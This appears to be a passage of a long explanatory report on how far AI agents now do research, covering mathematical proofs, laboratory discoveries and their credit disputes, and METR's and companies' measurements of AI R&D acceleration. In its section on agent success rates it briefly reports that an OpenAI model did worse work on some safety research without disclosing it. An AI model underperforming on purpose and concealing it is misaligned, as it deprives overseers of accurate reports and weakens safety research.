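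Epoch AI runs a related test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, on 50 unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts per problem, with programming and web search tools, and a solution counts in the headline results only after a mathematician confirms it. In July, Epoch AI (2026) removed two problems because their automatic verifiers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, and a third because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough.

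*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) gives the October count. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the model used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. The results filled 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, which is a very large number of new theorems. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. The four sets of problems differ too much for their success rates to measure progress.

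### Routine theory in optimisation and physical science

Most theoretical research does not concern famous problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira studied what ordinary agents could do in fields such as optimisation, thermodynamics and catalysis. Within weeks, their swarm of agents produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas, and proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that, in fields like theirs, agents could already take over much of theorists' routine work.

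The researchers found no major scientific error in the results they checked, and Lean or a similar program verified several of them. But they had not reviewed most of the output, and they acknowledge that some of it may be wrong or already known. Finding no errors in a small sample does not rule out a substantial error rate. If they had fully checked 20 independent results and found no errors, for example, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The results they checked first may also have been the easiest to check.

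Their claim is plausible for derivations that a computer can verify, because agents have now solved much harder problems of that type. It is less secure for models of physical systems, where a correct derivation can start from an unrealistic assumption. The two also judged their own experiment, so replications by other researchers would provide better evidence. They have released the agents' unedited output and invited others to repeat the procedure in their own fields.

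In October, OpenAI announced a proof that certain quantum field theories exist as rigorous mathematics, including the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Its models wrote the first part in September and finished checking that part in Lean on 16 October. Woit (2026), in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, objected that the company had published only a press release, which did not make clear exactly what it had proved. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results also called on it to publish the details immediately.

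A proof that a theory is consistent does not show that it describes nature. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The article argues that physics will always need experiments to decide between theories that are equally sound mathematically.

### Problems that people had already posed

Solving a famous problem is different from choosing a worthwhile one. By the time an agent attempted the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had spent 167 years establishing why it mattered, connecting it to other fields and inventing tools to study it. Defector argues that good conjectures are limited and that mathematicians come up with new ones by struggling with old ones. That struggle also develops their taste, and a machine that simply settles the questions could interrupt it.

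This objection is largely right, because most of these results solve fixed problems and do not show that an agent can decide what a field should study next. But a long-standing problem fixes little beyond the final goal. The agent still has to choose an approach, invent intermediate results and decide when to give up on an idea. According to Scientific American, Claude also changed the goal in the zeta-zero run, quickly giving up on the hypothesis itself and turning to a similar question it could answer. Knowing which related question it can answer is part of research taste, although mathematicians had already been working on this one for decades.

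Developing new concepts may be a better test of whether agents can match the best mathematicians. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If specialists find a new theory in the Riemann proof, agents will have done some of the most creative work in mathematics. If the proof instead turns out to be a vast combination of known techniques, then existing tools could solve more mathematical problems than most experts believed.

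### Credit and earlier human work

People were already close to some of the results that AI companies announced. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent about a year working with Claude and Codex to extend a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa on the breakdown of fluid flows. In mid-August they proved results for two related systems of equations, and they posted the proofs the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

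OpenAI says that it started its run after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. Buckmaster says that the company asked him for details and offered computing power before telling him about its proof. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's unpublished work. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The rumour itself helped OpenAI decide where to spend millions of dollars, because it suggested that a famous problem might now be solvable. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

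Mathematicians also objected to the ten results from August. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. One of the two improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions, and Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says OpenAI effectively plagiarised his research. OpenAI had said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but later corrected that statement.

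These disputes affect how much of the discovery can be credited to the agents, not whether the theorems are true. When a proof adds one step to a recent human idea, that step may still be difficult and valuable, but calling the problem untouched for a decade overstates the agent's contribution. Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, and their colleagues expect them to cite them. When an agent leaves out its sources, it is harder to judge how original its work is.

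## Results in laboratory science

A claim about cells or materials needs a physical experiment, whereas a proof checker can settle a mathematical claim on a computer. Somebody has to set up, run and interpret the experiment, and the answer is usually less definite. Automating this work means automating both the reasoning (choosing which mechanism to attack and which compound to try, and working out what a surprising result means) and the physical tasks, such as measuring out liquids and loading instruments. Adam, the robot scientist that studied yeast, did some of both in 2009, but most recent systems do mainly one or the other.

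### Robin's drug for the retina

Robin is a set of agents from FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory. It proposes treatments for a disease and analyses the experiments that test them. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) described the system in a preprint, *Robin*, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

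The researchers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. The one it picked involves certain retinal cells that normally swallow worn-out material from the light-sensing cells but do this less well in patients. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might help the cells swallow more. The researchers tested the five it ranked highest.

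People did all the laboratory work and changed one part of the plan. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them, because those were available. One of the five candidates, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more beads. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment, which showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. It also proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

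Ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold by Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold by a person's analysis of the same data. Both analyses support the claim that the drug has an effect, but the measured size of the effect can depend heavily on which cells the analyst counts and how brightly a cell must glow to qualify. For example, a strict cutoff might count 2% of untreated cells and 15% of treated ones, a 7.5-fold increase, while a looser cutoff might count 40% and 70% of the same cells, a 1.75-fold increase.

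The idea was only partly new. Researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the "wet" form of the disease, and one paper that Robin found had shown that the first compound helps weak retinal cells swallow more. Robin connected published facts, which can still be valuable because people often make such connections late. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose action on cells was well understood by 2010. Researchers discovered only ten years later, by screening, that it can protect hearing.

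The *Nature* version adds a test in primary human retinal cells, which come directly from human tissue (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*). That result makes the effect more believable. Robin also produced hypotheses for ten other diseases, but the preprint reports laboratory tests for only one disease, which is too few to calculate a success rate.

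### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

A paper on Google's Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses and supplied some of ERA's ideas, appeared in *Nature* the same week. The system used Gemini 2.0. In one project, scientists asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked some of its proposals to test. Those drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. In another, the system proposed targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at those targets reduced scarring in small lumps of lab-grown liver tissue.

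Its best-known test concerned how genes spread between bacteria, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, using its tail to attach to particular hosts. Some stretches of bacterial DNA can travel in a similar way. They build their own protein shell but no tail, yet José Penadés and colleagues had found the same elements in different species of bacteria. After years of experiments, the team worked out that the elements take tails from many different phages, so they can enter many different hosts.

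*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that when a research group put its question to Co-Scientist, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the confirmed mechanism. Co-Scientist took two days, while the group's research had taken about ten years. Nobody had published the answer when the group posed the question, which would be the natural argument against contamination.

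However, Co-Scientist had received the group's 2023 paper on how these elements take tails from phages. At the time, the researchers thought that an element could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it overlooked the assumed restriction that had hindered the researchers. Penadés has said that all the pieces had already been published and that the system put them together.

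Comparing two days with ten years is unfair to the scientists, who used those years to learn how the elements behave, arrive at a precise question and do the experiments that make the answer credible. Without those experiments, the top-ranked hypothesis would have been one of several plausible guesses. The other four hypotheses in the system's top five are a better test of its usefulness, because the group did not already know whether they were right. Some opened new lines of research in the group's laboratories, though that is still some way from a result.

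Undark cites a study in *Science Immunology* in which chatbots summarised vaccine research accurately but failed to produce insightful hypotheses or experiments. This does not contradict Co-Scientist's better result, because the chatbots lacked its procedure for criticising and ranking ideas.

### Designing proteins

Protein design gives agents a clearer target because a laboratory can measure whether one protein binds to another. In 2025 Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described in *Nature* the Virtual Lab, in which agents with different specialities, such as immunology and machine learning, held meetings led by an agent acting as head of the laboratory. The researchers set the goal of finding molecules that bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose to work with nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and to modify four known ones by combining existing protein-design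 programs.

Scientists then made and tested 92 of the designs. Two bound better to a recent variant and still bound to the original virus. The agents had made decisions that would normally need several specialists, but the experiment measured binding, which does not show that a nanobody prevents infection.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a larger campaign. Two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets, and two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) worked, including at least one for each of 14 targets. Anthropic says 10–15% is typical, but campaigns differ in how hard their targets are. One target, a protein called RBX1, allows a closer comparison because an earlier design competition had used it. Forty percent of the designs from one Claude model bound to RBX1, compared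 with 3.7% of the competition entries. On another target, none of 90 designs was confirmed to work.

People picked the targets, wrote instructions of about 30,000 tokens on how to design proteins, and supplied a lot of computing power. Claude decided where on each target the proteins should attach, which public design programs to use, and which candidates to submit. Anthropic gave no scientific guidance once the work had started. This was a fixed problem, in the sense used for other kinds of evidence, and Claude solved it at least as well as strong specialists.

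### Automating the hands

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells to make proteins. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots tested them, and the results informed the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making a test protein was about 40% below the previous best. The result covers one protein, and people still handled reagents and improved the procedure. The Liverpool robot chemist had worked in much the same way without a language model.

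Ross King's new system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden goes further in forming explanations. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, it starts from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A program searches these facts for logical rules, and combining the rules with measurements of the cells' chemistry gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The language model designs experiments to test the hypotheses and translates the designs into instructions for the machines, but it does not produce the hypotheses itself.

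The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids. Some failed, including a prediction that arginine would rescue yeast from lithium. Glutamate also did not protect the yeast from formic acid in the predicted way, but when the researchers fed the measurements back into the system, it pointed to a related substance, aminoadipate. Adding aminoadipate improved growth in formic acid by about 7% for each additional millimole per litre, an effect nobody had demonstrated before. The finding is small, but the system used a failed prediction to reach a better one, which the agents in the shadow evaluations of AI research seldom managed.

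Other projects show how far the automation of physical lab work can advance separately from the automation of ideas. AutoDNA ran for about 200 hours with little human help. Run time measures how well a system keeps working and recovers from faults, not whether its research question is worthwhile. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes robots that helped a team test 30 catalysts in two hours. The project's main innovation was to let chemists inspect what a statistical model had learned from the tests and correct it using their knowledge of the reactions.

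Google has also begun to connect Co-Scientist to equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026), Co-Scientist designed a safe way to make MXenes, materials built from very thin sheets, in a partly automated reactor. The product was layered and had important structural similarities to the intended material. These similarities are weaker evidence of success than identifying the product as that material would be, as chemists' objections to the A-Lab showed.

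| System | Source of the ideas | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | Agents, after people chose the disease | People |
| Co-Scientist in biology | Agents; people chose what to test | People |
| Virtual Lab | Agents, after people set the goal | People |
| Claude's protein designs | Agents using specialist programs | Outside companies |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | GPT-5, for one type of mixture | Robots, with some human handling |
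| Chalmers yeast system | Logical rules and data; people chose what to test | Robots; people moved plates and refilled supplies |

The systems that could choose from the widest range of ideas relied on people to do the lab work, while the most automated laboratories tested fairly simple changes to a mixture. This is partly an engineering problem, because robots need a standard procedure and an original idea may require one that nobody has automated.

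### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic set up a biology group in 2026. That September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited Claude with an autonomous discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, recognisable by its rows of repeated DNA, that biologists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

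Anthropic's scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and supplied five known ones. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They looked at more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a row of repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme in the DNA of some unusually large phages. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

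Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, explains that biologists already knew of the enzyme. The repeats and a partner gene appear to be new. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that human scientists did the laboratory work. Early experiments indicated that the phage copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. Nobody knows what the system does, so it is too early to call it a gene-editing tool.

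Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had studied these enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding". Mestre had shared drafts and analyses with Claude, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries the CNN report. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks the model may have been trained on information from it, but thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

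Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, describes messages and figures that support Mestre's account of his research. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group had identified the repeats more than a year before the announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

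The published evidence does not show that Mestre's material reached the model. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the session records show Claude recognising the repeats in the raw DNA, and traces this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent spotted the pattern itself. It is weaker evidence about why the search led there, and according to the Irish Times, Anthropic's scientists did not describe their exact prompts. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas points out, so the people giving the "high-level direction" knew where interesting enzymes tend to turn up.

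A model could have learned about the enzymes from a patent application rather than a private source. A company Mestre had consulted for filed one covering them in 2023, and such applications usually become public after about 18 months. Releasing the prompts and complete logs would help show how much guidance the agents had. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his findings. Success would largely rule out a leak, though failure might only mean that the model was too weak.

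If the agents found the system independently, the Copenhagen work weakens Anthropic's claim to have been first but strengthens the case that the agents have some research taste, because they picked from thousands of candidates one that a specialist had considered worth years of study. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called it a real shift that the agents had to judge what was interesting, but said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

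### What slows laboratory research

Faster thinking by an agent does not make cells grow faster. Claude designed its proteins in sessions of one or two days, but testing such designs takes weeks. If each round of design and testing takes four weeks, an agent can complete 13 rounds in a year, whereas AlphaEvolve could score thousands of programs in one search. Running many experiments at once helps when they all use the same procedure, as at Ginkgo, but not when each experiment depends on the previous result.

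Measurements also vary from one sample to the next. Suppose that a treatment changes average growth by *d*, and that individual cultures vary with a standard deviation of *σ*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about

*n* = 16 × (*σ*/*d*)²

cultures in each group. If the effect is as large as the standard deviation, 16 treated and 16 untreated cultures are enough. If it is a quarter of that size, the researcher needs 256 of each. Producing more hypotheses creates a further problem. If all 1,933 of the yeast hypotheses were false and the laboratory tested each at the 5% threshold, about 97 would appear to succeed by chance.

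Published papers give agents a distorted picture of what works, because scientists seldom publish failures. Suppose 20 laboratories try a useless compound, one gets a positive result by luck, and only that one writes a paper. An agent that reads everything in print will find one success and no failures. Both the Robin and Co-Scientist papers call for better access to negative and unpublished results, according to Clinical Laboratory International. The Chalmers system records its own failures. When it proposed that proline would protect yeast from formic acid, it gave the experiment a lower priority because earlier measurements in its database contradicted the idea.

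Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which Collins found very hard to pass on in writing. Robin outlines experiments, and people have to turn the outlines into precise instructions. Yuval Elani, who develops biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Advice from a language model doesn't necessarily give people that skill. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), access to mid-2025 models did not significantly help novices complete a core set of tasks in a real laboratory.

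Agents are further along with interpreting measurements. In a test on a single chemical sample, Claude Opus 5 used the instruments' raw files to estimate the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It also proposed the same follow-up check that the laboratory had run. It first reported that four signals had vanished in that check, when only two had, but it caught the mistake itself.

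### From a candidate to a drug or a material

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to R&D World. Most of the results above come from early in that process. A compound that works on cells may break down in the body, fail to reach the right tissue or cause harm at the dose needed for it to work. Researchers test for such problems in animals and then in people, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

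Regulators in Japan have already judged ripasudil safe enough to use in the eye. But glaucoma drugs like it act mainly at the front of the eye, and macular degeneration damages the back. Researchers would have to show that enough of the drug reaches the retina, that helping cells swallow more debris slows the disease, and that patients keep more of their sight. Because the disease progresses slowly, measuring the effect on sight would take a long trial. Claude's proteins are at an earlier stage than ripasudil. Anthropic describes tight binding as just the first step towards a drug, and small binding proteins like these are not yet a standard type of medicine.

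Scannell and Bosley's work on drug screening suggests that agents would help more by finding a better test, or a better reason to believe that a mechanism matters in people, than by supplying more candidates for the same test. Robin chose both a mechanism and a test, but only trials in patients can show whether it chose well.

New materials also take a long time to reach use, though they don't need clinical trials. A catalyst that performs well for two hours may wear out after a month, and a powder that a robot can make by the gram may be too expensive or too variable to make by the tonne. Engineers have to test each material inside the device it is meant for, under the conditions in which customers will use it, and if they find a fault, the work can return to the laboratory.

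## Measurements inside AI companies and surveys of researchers

Agents probably do more research at the companies that build them than anywhere else. AI research mostly runs on computers, so agents rarely have to wait for physical experiments, and staff can use new models before anyone outside the company. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much agents contribute to their work. Some figures measure activity, such as hours of agent time or lines of code. Others are estimates of how often agents succeed, how much faster people work, or how quickly the company's models improve.

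### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of having an automated research intern within a year. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI also wrote the definition of the intern, which covers only specified tasks carried out under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

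By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's November figures, reports an elevenfold increase overall, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

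An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running, so it measures effort rather than results. A researcher who runs four agents on the same problem for eight hours and keeps the best answer has used four agent-workdays to get one answer. Spending doesn't measure results either. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the tenth of researchers who used the most each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The researchers evidently find agents worth running, though they don't pay for the agent time themselves.

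OpenAI sorted its agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases and found growth in all of them, but writing research and infrastructure code was by far the largest use, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. High-level planning took up only a small share. This doesn't prove that agents plan badly, since researchers may keep the planning for themselves.

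Of the tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, according to Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026). This figure doesn't distinguish small interventions, such as correcting a file name, from large ones, such as pointing out that the whole approach is wrong.

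### How often the agents succeed alone

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish a task without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 35% when launching training runs, 29% when building environments for training and testing models, and 25% when writing the software that runs finished models.

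This variation makes the rise since March harder to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. Suppose that agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the requests, the overall success rate is 30.5%. If it grows to four tenths, the rate rises to 47%, although the agents have not improved. People may instead give a new model harder work because they trust it more, and the average would then understate the improvement. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

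TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A fault in infrastructure code tends to show up quickly because other programs depend on the code, while a weak analysis can pass as a success, so these rates don't necessarily mean that agents are better at science than at engineering. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as in the workflow tests. OpenAI separately found that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, so a low success rate doesn't always reflect a lack of ability.

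Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts would suggest. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which are tidier than real work. This is a fair criticism of treating benchmark scores as a measure of performance at work. But busy researchers may also write vague requests or step in before the agent can recover from a mistake, so the companies' figures partly measure how people use the agents.

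### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its staff about the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the key ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and on post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour) credited people with all the main ideas, although models helped carry them out. Researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage, had developed some of their designs with Codex, and one credited an agent with important ideas. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this advantage would last.

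In the same report, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, which implies an uplift of 10/6, or about 1.7. The true figure would be lower if the last four people add less than the first six. Staff may also have overstated how many colleagues they would give up, because the choice was hypothetical.

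### Anthropic's code counts and staff polls

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of this code, while the engineers directed and reviewed its work. The rise began in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and became steeper in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

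Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. People also write programs they would once have done without when code takes less effort to produce. But some of the gain is probably real. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase implies a more than twofold uplift for individual researchers.

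Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double their estimate a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a twelvefold gain would let someone do 40 hours of work in three hours and 20 minutes.

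An earlier poll, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, had put the productivity multiplier at four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this applied to all of a person's work, the company would value its AI tools as much as having staff who worked four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post's author considered this very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the real figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

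In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and question framing, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate this kind of effect.

### METR's trials with developers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had cut their time by about a fifth, so they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

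The slowdown result is out of date because the tools have changed so much since early 2025. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times is a more lasting finding. The developers knew the work well and had just done it themselves, yet on average they believed the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

METR began a new trial in August 2025 to update the result, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). In February, METR (2026) concluded that these figures were unreliable and that the method no longer worked, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without AI.

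Even among developers who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can badly distort its result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six. With AI, all ten take 68 hours instead of 100, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

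Lower pay probably made the problem worse, since METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. Task times also became hard to measure, because developers would start an agent and do something else while it worked. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates are likely too low, but it can't tell by how much. Both trials covered software work, so they provide evidence about the Build phase but almost none about choosing or judging research.

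### Surveys of technical workers and scientists

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work was overall with AI). The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x across three questions about value.

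The gain in speed and the gain in value can differ because people choose different tasks when they have AI. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and ten hours using AI to build data displays that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 130 hours, so the speed gain is 130/40, or about 3.3. But nobody would have spent 100 hours on those displays. If they are worth as much as 15 hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 45 hours instead of 40, and the gain in value is only about 1.1. Both figures are correct, but only the gain in value is much use for judging the pace of research.

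METR had several reasons to treat even the value figures with caution. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

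A survey of scientists suggests smaller gains. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, covers 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the scientists estimated that it saves them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would mean doing 40 hours' work in about 33, an uplift of 1.2.

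About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Similarly, Robin and Co-Scientist proposed more ideas than people could test in the laboratory.

Both surveys depend on how well people can imagine their work without AI. That gets harder over time, because fewer people remember how long a task used to take and many no longer do the same tasks. People are also likely to remember an afternoon when an agent did a week's work more clearly than the hours they spent checking its mistakes. Staff at an AI company may want to seem enthusiastic about a product they make, and many own shares in the company. METR's survey still gives a plausible range for what technical workers believe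 about their gains, and some of them may well be right.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Instead of relying on self-reports, researchers can measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, measures of how efficiently the company trains models, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

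METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in one of its system cards. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

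METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, since compute was growing no faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

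The comparison depends heavily on the growth rate in the earlier period. If the index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. But if the earlier period included a few unusually slow years and the company's normal rate was 20, the ratio is about 1.4. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has at times understated real-world effects.

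Agents mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The finding of a doubled pace is therefore evidence that agents help researchers a lot, but not that they can replace them.

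Outsiders can't fully check the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

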